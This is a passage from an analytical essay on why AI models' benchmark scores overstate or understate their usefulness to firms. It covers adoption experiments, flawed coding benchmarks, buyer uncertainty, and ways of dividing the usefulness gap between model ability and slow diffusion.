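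The firms that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms did, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for staff was no higher, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a survey, in which the firms that reorganise may simply be the better-run ones. As a further safeguard, the plan that the three researchers registered in 2025, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, had a computer sort firms by continent, business stage and existing AI use before assigning them to the two groups.

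The revenue figure deserves some caution, though. Revenue was a secondary outcome in the plan, behind the number of AI uses and an index of the firm's progress. The results also cover 70 fewer firms than the 585 listed as enrolled in the plan. If struggling firms dropped out of one group more often than the other, that would distort the comparison.

A few very successful firms can also raise a group's average a lot. Suppose each group had 250 firms and the untrained ones earned $1,000 each. If ten trained firms each earned an extra $22,500, the trained group's average would rise to $1,900, even if the other 240 gained nothing. Kim and colleagues found the largest revenue gains at the 90th percentile and above, so a typical trained firm may have earned far less than 1.9 times what a typical untrained firm did. They take the larger gains at the top as a sign that AI raises the upper range of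 what firms can achieve.

The workshops also urged founders to build AI into their products, so some of the extra revenue may have come from customers who wanted an AI product rather than from better production.

It is also unclear whether the training raised what the models could do or only how many tasks the firms gave them. The researchers describe the obstacle as a "mapping problem", meaning that firms have to discover where in their production AI creates value. A founder who learns that a model can draft bids, not just emails, has adopted it for another task without making it any better at drafting bids, so this part of the result looks like ordinary diffusion inside a firm. Some firms went further, such as a field-services company described in the Harvard summary, which replaced a chain of dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection with linked AI modules. Each module can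 use the previous one's output, which may well make the model better at the later steps.

The firms were all start-ups in a virtual accelerator programme, as Nielsen notes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. Young companies have few settled routines to undo, so we can infer little from the results about how quickly a bank could do the same. The evidence for larger organisations is weaker. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. This fits the experiment, but Anthropic sells the product, and companies that reorganised without benefit may have stopped being customers.

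### What experienced users get from the same model

A user's skill is part of x too. *Anthropic Economic Index report: Learning curves* (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using a million conversations sampled from a week in February 2026. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The report's headline figure, a 10% higher success rate, seems to be based on this difference.

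Experienced users might bring easier tasks. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a specific company, the difference shrank to about 3 points, or about 4 points when the researchers also accounted for the model, the purpose and the user's country. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, told Axios that the analysis shows people can develop skills that get more value out of a language model (*Behind the Curtain — America's next class war*, 2026).

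The report itself is more cautious than that. It compares different people in one week rather than following the same people as they learn. Early users may always have been more skilled, and people who got poor results may have left. Departures alone could produce a gap similar to the one Anthropic found. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all new users succeed 70% of the time, half succeed 50% of the time, and nobody improves. New users then average 60%. If half of the weaker group leaves within six months, the remaining users average just over 63%, about 3 points higher.

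Anthropic also had Claude itself judge whether each conversation had succeeded. Experienced users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude to improve a piece of work, and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. If they succeeded more often because they did more of the work themselves, the success rate overstates what they gained. To judge the gain, an employer would need to know how long each task took.

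There may be learning here, but the evidence for its size is poor. Even if practice produced all 4 points, its effect would be small compared with that of the harness on ARC-AGI-3.

The idea that people discover a technology's value by using it predates chatbots. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economist Nathan Rosenberg distinguished learning by doing, in which manufacturers get better at making a product, from learning by using, in which customers find out how it performs over a long working life. Aircraft were his main example. Airlines had to fly jets for years to learn how much maintenance the engines needed and how long they could safely run between overhauls.

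Rosenberg divided this knowledge into two kinds. Embodied knowledge went back to the manufacturers, who used it to improve the next design. Disembodied knowledge changed only how airlines ran the aircraft they already had. In the notation used here, disembodied knowledge improves x and embodied knowledge improves a later m. Disembodied knowledge can later become embodied. For example, a lawyer may learn that a model drafts better contracts if she first tells it which side she represents. If the developer then trains the next model to ask, a beginner gets the better contract too, and the lawyer's skill no longer gives her an advantage.

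### Memory that somebody has already written

Programming agents may owe part of their success to codebases, which nobody built for them. In his conversation with Amodei, Patel called a codebase "an external scaffold of memory" and doubted that many other jobs have anything like it. Programmers have to write down everything their software does because it won't run otherwise, while a sales manager has no such reason to write down which customers hate phone calls.

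Amodei drew a different conclusion from the same fact. A new programmer might need six months to understand a codebase, while a model can read it into its context, the text it can work with at one time. If that gives the model everything the programmer would have learned, he argued, it doesn't need to learn on the job. He estimated that a million tokens of context is equivalent to days of human learning, perhaps more.

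They could both be right. Coding agents may manage without on-the-job learning because the memory is already there, while agents in other jobs may fail without it. An insurer could then close the gap by writing down how it handles claims, or an AI company could close it with a model that remembers what staff tell it. Writing down the process changes x and adding memory to the model changes m, but the insurer might see the same improvement from either. In February 2026, Amodei thought there was a good chance that models would have this kind of memory within a year or two.

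However, a codebase is not always enough. The experienced open-source programmers who took about 19% longer with AI in early 2025 were working on projects with plenty of existing code. Models were much weaker then, but code also often leaves out why someone chose to write it that way and what the maintainers will reject. A better test of Patel's idea would be to give two similar departments the same model, have one write down its procedures, and see how much better the model does there.

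### What a check is worth

A firm can also invest in catching a model's errors. With the earlier figures, a correct result saves $100, an error costs $400 and integration costs $20 a task. A system that is right 80% of the time therefore loses the firm $20 a task:

0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 400 − 20 = −20

Now suppose the firm adds a check that costs $10 a task and catches 75% of the errors. When the check catches one, the firm does the task itself, so it saves nothing on that task but avoids the $400 loss. Errors get through on only 5% of tasks, and the loss becomes a gain of $30:

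0.80 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 − 20 − 10 = 30

A system that is right 90% of the time earns the same amount without a check:

0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 400 − 20 = 30

The firm's accounts can't show whether it has a 90% system or an 80% system with a decent check. A manager whose 80% system loses money could blame the model or the lack of a check, and fixing either would add $50 a task.

The example assumes that the check never rejects correct work. If it rejected one correct result in ten, the firm would redo those tasks too, and its gain would fall to $22.

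The value of the check also depends on the model. It adds $50 a task when the system is right 80% of the time, but only $20 at 90%. Above about 96.7%, it costs more than it saves. A firm that expects a much better model next year may therefore have a good reason not to build the check now, since it would soon discard it. To an outsider, this would look like slow adoption.

Other investments may become more valuable as models improve. For example, a well-organized archive of claims is much more useful to a model that can follow it than to one that can't. So there is no general rule about whether a firm should build first or wait for a better model.

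### Whether the ability itself is fixed

Someone who thinks the two explanations are separable can reply that changing the harness did not alter Astra's weights, the numbers that training produced. A woman who fails a written driving test because she forgot her glasses, and passes the next day with them on, knew the rules of the road both times. On this view, a model likewise has a fixed latent ability, and x only affects how much of it appears.

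There is some statistical support for treating ability as one stable quantity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that each model has a single capability, Cₘ, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D_b. They predicted every score from the difference between them:

score = σ(α_b × (Cₘ − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0% and 100%, and α_b controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The equation does not include x. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It would have accounted for less if a model's results varied erratically from one test to the next.

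But all of those scores come from tests, and test conditions are more like one another than like an insurer's inboxes. The fit is evidence that a model that does well on some benchmarks will do well on others, but it doesn't show how well the model will do at work. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the harness and the computing power used, and that these often differ from those in real products. They also call the single number a simplification. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

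It is harder to tell whether investment around a model adds to its ability than whether glasses add to an exam candidate's. We know what normal eyesight is, so we know that glasses restore an ability rather than add one. A calculator in a maths exam is a less clear case, while a friend who whispers the answers is plainly doing part of the exam for the candidate. A model has no equivalent of normal eyesight. Its weights do nothing until some software runs them, gives them a prompt and selects which output to keep, so nobody can observe the model's ability without choosing a setup.

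Sometimes the model supplies part of x itself. In a further trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find its way, added others for combat and for the patrols' movements, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize counts the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no such tools. But building these tools took a good deal of ability on Astra's part, and a weaker model in the same harness would probably have built worse ones.

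Fixed weights guarantee that the function from each possible setup to the model's results stays the same. This is enough to keep m and x distinct as concepts, but it doesn't give a single number for the model's ability that anyone could compare with a firm's results.

### Capability at its best and out of the box

Getting that number requires choosing a setup, and the choice largely determines which explanation accounts for more of the gap. Suppose a model completes 90% of a certain kind of task in its developer's test setup, and no other setup does better. With the default settings it completes 60%. A firm whose staff often forget to give it the right documents gets 50%. The gap between the test score and the firm's result is 40 points.

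One definition of capability is the best result a model achieves over all setups, or the maximum of f(m, x) over x. The model's capability is then 90%, so the test was accurate. The firm has failed to use 40 points of that capability, and the whole gap is diffusion lag.

Capability can also be defined as what the model does out of the box, which is 60% here. Of the 40-point gap, 30 points are then ability that the test led people to expect and the model lacks, and 10 come from the firm's poor use of it. The measurements are the same, but slow adoption now explains a quarter of the gap instead of all of it.

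OpenAI tends towards the first definition. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%, and the company's idea of a capability overhang also starts from the most that models can do. Patel's comparison with new employees is closer to the second, because a firm doesn't have to build a memory for someone it hires.

The best-setup definition doesn't restrict what counts as part of the setup. If the setup can include a human expert who corrects every answer, then every model is capable of anything the expert can do. Even if human help is excluded, nobody can try every setup, so a model may be capable of more than its best known result shows. Sol, for example, seemed very poor at ARC-AGI-3 until someone changed two settings. People who attribute the gap to slow adoption can therefore always say that a failing model needs a better harness that nobody has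 thought of yet, just as Patel can always say that a better model would have overcome the obstacle.

A model's out-of-the-box capability also depends on which features the developer includes in its product. OpenAI includes features in ChatGPT that a programmer who connects a model to her own software may have to turn on herself. When a developer adds such a feature to its product, the out-of-the-box capability rises even though the model's weights haven't changed.

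A more useful definition of capability for a buyer is the best result she can get for a given amount of money. With little to spend, she gets something close to the default settings, and with more she can pay for documentation, training and checks. But capability then depends on the buyer as well as the model. A large insurer can spread the setup cost over far more claims than a small broker can, so the same model may be 90% capable for the insurer and 60% capable for the broker.

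## How poor tests slow adoption and slow adoption keeps tests poor

The break-even rule compares a system's reliability with the reliability a firm requires. But a manager deciding whether to buy a system doesn't know how reliable it is. She acts on believed reliability, the success rate she expects based on test scores, other customers' reports and her own trials. If the tests are poor, she may turn down a system that would have paid for itself.

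### What a score does to a buyer's belief

In an invented market, good AI systems get 95% of a firm's tasks right and bad ones get 70%. A buyer thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad, so she expects it to get 82.5% right. As before, a correct result saves her $100, an error costs $400 and integration costs $20 a task, so she needs 84% to break even. To expect that, she would have to be at least 56% confident that the system is good.

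The system then passes a well-known test. Good systems pass it 90% of the time, but bad ones pass it 80% of the time, because the answers have leaked. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is good, given that it passed, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

Her estimate of the system's reliability rises only to 83.2%, and she still doesn't buy it. If bad systems passed the test only 20% of the time, the same result would make her 82% confident that the system was good. She would then estimate its reliability at 90.5% and buy it.

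If the system is good, the weak test costs her $55 a task in lost gains. An economist would see a firm that had failed to adopt a useful product and would probably call it diffusion lag. Yet a better test would have removed the lag without any change to the system or the firm.

Poor tests slow adoption only when buyers suspect that they are poor. A buyer who mistook the leaked test for the informative one would adopt the system, and 47% of the time it would be a bad one that loses her $70 a task. Some of the hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model may have made this kind of mistake.

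### Waiting and piloting

A doubtful buyer can also run a pilot. Suppose she has 3,000 tasks. If she buys based on the weak test alone, she can expect to lose about $11,500. If a pilot first showed her whether the system was good or bad, she would buy only a good one, and her expected gain would be about $87,000 before the cost of the pilot. Fifty tasks would usually be enough to tell, since a good system would get 47 or 48 right and a bad one about 35.

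A firm can also learn how to use AI by running a pilot. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait and decide later. Deploying earns money at once, but the firm can't recover the installation cost, and the installed system captures only a fraction of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less and builds skills the firm can use later, such as preparing data and judging outputs. Waiting is free, but the firm doesn't build those skills.

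In this model, greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can still choose not to deploy if progress disappoints. This uncertainty does not change the value of deploying now. A pilot is better than waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs.

Faster progress can even delay adoption. If we leave out what a firm learns from full use, faster expected progress favours waiting whenever the firm's chance of wanting AI later is greater than ρ, the share of later improvement that a system installed today would capture. For example, if a firm is 80% sure that it will want AI next year, and a system installed today would capture only half of the year's improvement, news of faster progress would give the firm more reason to wait.

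Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, assumes that a company can learn how good AI has become just by waiting. If tests are poor, the company may know little more after a year than it did at the start. Waiting then helps only if other companies adopt AI and report their results, but they have the same reason to wait.

### When buyers can't tell good from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that this kind of ignorance can ruin a market. His example was used cars, but the argument also works for AI systems. Suppose a good system is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs its maker $70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If half the systems are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $60,000. The makers of good systems can't cover their costs, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only bad systems remain, they offer at most $20,000.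 Nobody sells a good system, although each sale would have created $30,000 of value.

Sellers can sometimes prevent this. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024), a paper on the use of AI in entrepreneurship research, notes that car dealers can signal quality and protect buyers with guarantees. AI companies offer trials and monthly subscriptions, and the largest have reputations to lose. Akerlof's argument therefore probably fits little-known vendors of specialised agents better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have not withdrawn from the market.

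In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the buyers' side of the argument with 330 online participants. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could delegate any of them to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Some participants saw accuracy labels, but a third of the lemons had labels that showed high accuracy.

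When six of the ten systems were lemons, the labels should have changed people's decisions about whether to delegate. A system picked at random was right 45% of the time, below the 55% the researchers expected from people working alone. Four of the six systems with a high label were good, so a random pick from those six was right 65% of the time. Yet participants who saw the labels delegated no more often than those who didn't. The participants with labels still earned more, because they chose better systems when they delegated.

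Other participants had full information in a market with nine lemons, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They delegated 57.7% of their decisions, significantly more than people with no information but far fewer than they should have. So better information can make adoption wiser, but it doesn't increase adoption as reliably as the Bayesian example implies. The participants earned only about ten pence per correct answer, and a firm with more at stake may reason more carefully. The experiment also had no real sellers, so it can't show whether the makers of good systems would leave the market.

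### How firms choose

A purchasing manager at a large bank might object that she ignores public benchmarks and tests each system on the bank's own work. The evidence partly supports her. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 AI agents in use or on trial, and on survey answers about 86 deployed systems. The interviewed teams chose models by testing the strongest ones available to them on their own application. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of test tasks and relied instead on monitoring, users' comments and A/B tests, which compare two versions with real users.

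Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and studied agents that had already reached at least a pilot. Their results therefore don't cover firms that distrusted the scores and never began adopting agents.

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. The Bayesian example would lead us to expect this when most systems pass, because passing the leaked test raises the buyer's confidence by only three percentage points, while failing lowers it by 17. Interviewees who worked on products or policy often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, even some their own organisations had built.

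*EnterpriseVal* (2026) blames the need for benchmarks to work for every organisation. Whether a credit analyst can rely on an AI's analysis of a loan depends on her bank's documents, its credit policy and how much time its reviewers have. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends using public scores as a first filter to narrow down what a bank has to test for itself. This advice isn't evidence of what banks do, but it is consistent with what Hardy's interviewees said about low scores.

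Public scores therefore seem to influence which systems a large firm tries more than whether it buys one. Unreliable scores still add to the firm's costs, because it has to do its own testing. A trial, like integration, costs more per task when a firm has fewer tasks, so small firms are more likely to depend on public tests or go without AI.

### Little use, little evidence

A firm that runs a trial learns much of what a test writer needs to know, such as what the real tasks look like and which mistakes do harm, but it usually has little reason to publish this. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) complain that each firm pays to solve the same evaluation problem separately, and that the results don't add up to anything others can use.

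Some evidence also arrives slowly. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed built an agent for insurance approvals and got feedback only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. Teams in regulated fields had little public data to test on, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own.

Where few firms use AI, there is even less evidence to share. Test writers then rely on what they can get, such as exam questions and public code, so their tests remain unlike the work firms do. Buyers stay unsure, and few adopt AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj say that researchers rarely check benchmarks against results in actual use, and they call for shared datasets from deployments. Such datasets would help break this loop, but nobody can collect them until some firms deploy the systems.

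The loop is probably weakest in programming. A programmer can often check an agent's work within minutes by running the code, so she can find out how reliable the agent is without a benchmark.

### Two audits of coding tests

Even in programming, wide use has not produced good tests. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

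OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. One problem's tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, and the flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. But a model that solved all the rest would score only about 84%, so the best models may have been much closer to the real maximum than 80.9% suggests. Because of these flaws, the scores understate what the models can do.

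The same audit showed that flawed tests can also pass models that have memorized the answer, as well as fail models that solve the problem. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, so they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, it had memorized an unstated requirement from the software's release notes.

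OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents working with a human researcher identified 27.4% as broken, and a separate group of software engineers identified 34.1%. Some tests reject correct work, and others check so little that they pass incomplete work.

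The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the other tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether it overstates or understates the models' ability.

Wide use of AI at work can expose failures that a test missed, which can then be used to correct it. But a test can become less reliable when it is widely used, because developers who advertise their scores have a reason to train their models to do well on it. Better models help fix tests. OpenAI found that AI agents could inspect tasks and past attempts for flaws that would once have been impractical to find.

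### Tests that wear out

Esposito and Zhang model a test's validity as something that progress in AI uses up. In their model, a system's score is

score = q + ξ + ε / B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the test's validity. When B falls, the noise has a larger effect. For example, if a test loses 30% of its validity each year and nobody renews it, B falls to about half in two years, which doubles the noise.

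A question adds most to B when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and it adds less if its answer has leaked. As models improve, someone must keep writing harder questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises ever more steeply, because few experts can do it. The organisation that pays for a test receives only part of the benefit, so it spends less on renewing the test than would be best for everyone.

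The model fits FrontierMath's hardest tier, which stopped distinguishing between strong systems about 14 months after its release. But it defines validity as the ability to tell the best systems apart, which a buyer may not need. If every leading system passes a sound test of reading invoices, the test can't rank them, but the buyer has learned that any of them will do. A new mathematics test might rank them perfectly without showing whether they can read invoices. The model therefore leaves out most of the problem of construct validity.

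It also has no mechanism that makes the bias grow as answers leak. So it predicts noisier scores as a test wears out, whereas leaks mostly raise scores.

The evidence for rising costs comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The hardest quarter of its tasks paid a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. This suggests that skilled evaluators are scarce, but the data come from one company and cover more than test writing. Questions can also be hard for AI without being hard for people, as the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 show. Firms that use AI come across difficult cases in their ordinary work, so wider adoption could make tests cheaper to renew if firms shared those cases. The model doesn't include this effect.

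### Tests that guide and tests that certify

Some tests only have to guide development. The Stanford computer scientist Koyejo, who also worked on the interviews with Hardy, compares these tests to a compass in *Compass and certificate* and contrasts them with tests that certify a product as ready for use. When researchers made a fresh version of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. A developer could therefore have used the old test to choose the better of two models, but a customer who needed 90% accuracy could not have relied on it.

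Koyejo warns that the ranking can also be wrong, for instance if some developers train towards a test more than others do. A developer misled by a test usually wastes only its own time and money, but when someone wrongly certifies a product, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

A firm that distrusts a test can run a pilot before deciding. A hospital, for example, could run a sepsis tool in the background for three months and compare its warnings with what happened to the patients. A regulator that has to approve the tool for every hospital often can't run a pilot like this. It can order audits or recalls later, or allow a limited, reversible release, but to approve a product in advance it needs public evidence that stays reliable even when companies are trying hard to meet the standard.

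Regulators have such evidence in some narrow areas, including medical devices and aviation, but Koyejo thinks we mostly don't yet know how to produce it for general-purpose AI. Where the law requires approval, the lack of a good test can therefore delay adoption even by firms whose own pilot projects have convinced them that the system works.

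## Whether the gap can be divided into shares

Even if tests and adoption affect each other, a researcher might hope to measure ability on its own and attribute the rest of the usefulness gap to slow adoption. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) make the best case for this in *GDPval*. They point out that societies took years or decades to reorganise around electricity, aeroplanes and computers, so adoption and growth figures lag far behind what a technology can do. They propose testing models directly on real work instead.

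### What GDPval holds fixed

To build GDPval, experienced professionals turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's product with a person's, without being told which was which. In 2025 they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. The judgements are noisy, since experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

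This design keeps most adoption problems, such as a slow legal department or a badly kept archive, out of the score. The model gets the same request and files as the person, and the graders judge the finished work whether or not any firm would use it.

But GDPval excludes these problems by giving the model the full context in the request, which many firms don't do. Workers often have to find that context for themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that require a firm's own software, conversations with coworkers or a lot of unwritten knowledge. In a side experiment, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval therefore measures what a model can do when it is well briefed, which is only one of the conditions it might meet at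 work.

The speed estimates show how much the surrounding work matters. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as an expert. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that the popular claim of a roughly hundredfold advantage ignores the cost of specifying the task, checking the result and integrating it. Patwardhan and colleagues did allow for checking in a second estimate. An expert needed 404 minutes to do the average task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. If she tries GPT-5 once, and does the task herself whenever its version isn't good enough, the expected time is

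4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

Here 4.5 minutes is the time the model takes, and 0.61 is the share of attempts that don't beat the human version. The expert is now only 1.12 times as fast as she would be without AI. Even if every attempt beat the human version, she would be only 3.6 times as fast unless she also spent less time on review.

This estimate still leaves out integration and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It may also be too pessimistic, because experts would probably get quicker at reviewing and because it ignores the time firms spend reviewing human work.

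### Two insurers

Even a perfect measurement of ability wouldn't be enough to divide the gap. Suppose an insurer is considering an AI system for its claims. As before, a correct result saves $100 and an error costs $400. The system's test score implies that it will get 90% of claims right, but it gets only 80% right. Integration costs $60 a claim, and would cost $20 if the insurer first put its data in order. The break-even rule gives these average gains per claim:

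| First insurer | Integration costs $60 | Integration costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time (actual) | −$60 | −$20 |
| Right 90% of the time (as scored) | −$10 | +$30 |

The insurer is in the top left cell, while someone who trusts the score and assumes good integration expects it to be in the bottom right. The insurer will adopt the system if it becomes as reliable as its score implies and integration becomes cheaper, but not if only one of these happens. If an explanation's share is the portion of the missing adoption that fixing that problem alone would restore, each explanation has a share of 0%, even though fixing both problems would restore all of it.

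A second insurer has the same costs, but its system gets 85% of claims right and the score implies 95%.

| Second insurer | Integration costs $60 | Integration costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right 85% of the time (actual) | −$35 | +$5 |
| Right 95% of the time (as scored) | +$15 | +$55 |

Now either repair is enough by itself. Each explanation has a share of 100%, and the shares sum to 200%.

The interaction is 100% minus each of these sums. On the terrace, it was 20 of the 70 missing square metres. For the first insurer, it is all of the missing adoption, because neither repair raises adoption without the other. For the second, it is negative, because either repair alone is enough for adoption.

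The shares also depend on whether the researcher measures adoption or money. The second insurer is missing $55 a claim. Cheaper integration alone would recover $5 of that, or 9%, and better reliability alone would recover $15, or 27%. These shares sum to 36% of the missing money, while the shares of missing adoption, calculated from the same four cells, sum to 200%.

Sometimes a different scale removes the interaction. The terrace's length and width multiply, so their logarithms add. On a logarithmic scale, the short length accounts for 42% of the shortfall and the short width for 58%. Economists often divide growth into parts this way. But the method requires factors that multiply and an outcome above zero, so it can't be used for the two insurers, which both start with no adoption.

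The shares also depend on what "repairing" a measurement error means. The tables assume that the system improves until it matches its score, but a tester could instead correct the score. If the first insurer's system had been correctly scored at 80%, nobody would expect it to make money, even with $20 integration. The whole gap would disappear without any change at the insurer, and measurement error's share would be 100% instead of 0%.

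### Splitting the interaction

A researcher who needs shares that sum to 100% can use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join.

The two repairs can be made in either order. Cheaper integration brings about adoption at the first insurer only if it comes second, and at the second insurer only if it comes first. Its average share across the two orders is therefore 50% for each insurer, and the same is true of better reliability.

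Shapley's rule is a sensible way for partners to divide a bill, since the shares always sum to the total and interchangeable partners pay the same. But it gives both insurers the same answer when they need different advice. The first will waste its money unless it pays for both repairs, while the second needs only one and should choose the cheaper.

According to *Diversity and its causes*, an account of the biologist Richard Lewontin's work, he argued in 1974 that any division of a trait's variation between genes and environment depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". The same genes account for all the variation in a sample where everyone has the same environment, but may account for little of it where environments differ widely.

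Lewontin compared this with building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks.

His point about samples applies to the first insurer's table. Suppose one researcher surveys firms that all pay $20 for integration, half with the 80% system and half with the 90% system. Only the firms with the better system adopt, so reliability accounts for all the variation. Another researcher surveys firms that all have the 90% system, half paying $20 and half paying $60. In this sample, integration costs account for all the variation. Both calculations are correct, and every firm follows the same rule. Bick and colleagues' finding has the same limitation. They found that the task explains about 11% of the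 variation in whether workers use AI, but a different mix of tasks and workers could give a different percentage.

Variation between firms is also different from the gap itself. An obstacle that every firm faces equally accounts for none of the variation between them, but it may account for the whole gap.

### Comparing work with and without AI

Real studies can fill in part of such a table by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. In its early 2025 trial, METR decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task. Across 246 tasks, the 16 experienced open-source programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Slow adoption can't explain the lack of benefit in that setting, since more use would have made the developers slower. But the trial doesn't show how the same models would have done on newer projects, or with developers who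 had used them for another year.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten returning developers now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made developers less willing to take part. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

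Holding back tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of her time. If she holds back three of the tasks where it helps, the trial will show a saving of only 14%.

METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than its own figures suggest, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much. As people rely more on AI, it becomes harder to find anyone who will work without it for comparison. Adoption therefore affects both AI's value and researchers' ability to measure that value.

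The returning developers' change from 19% slower to 18% faster doesn't measure progress in AI alone either. The models improved between the trials, but the developers also chose different tasks and may have become more skilled at using AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) faced a similar problem in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Developers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately, so the researchers compared each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Hidden AI use was less likely then, but anything else that changed during the year could affect the comparison. To check for this, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

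### Changing only the judge

Another way to isolate measurement error is to keep a model's work the same and change who judges it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents. Most of the pull requests had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed.

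Maintainers are also fallible judges. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. On this scale, the agents' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when automated tests did. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

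METR also assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests had rejected. In a small check of 27 issues, it found one where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found that about 16% of the whole benchmark has tests that reject correct solutions. If METR's assumption is wrong more often than its check suggests, the true difference is smaller.

The 24 points measure how much the test overstates the usefulness of agents that had only one attempt and no feedback. Human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR says that its results don't establish a limit on what the agents can do, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. Some changes ignored a project's style rules, for example, which somebody could have given the agent in advance. Others failed to fix the fault or broke other code. If a firm writes down its rules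 and lets the agent revise its work, the difference may shrink without a new model. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may also be out of date.

### Better models or more practice

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tried to separate the effects of better models from those of more experienced users. They studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. They counted the pull requests merged into the company's code per engineer per month.

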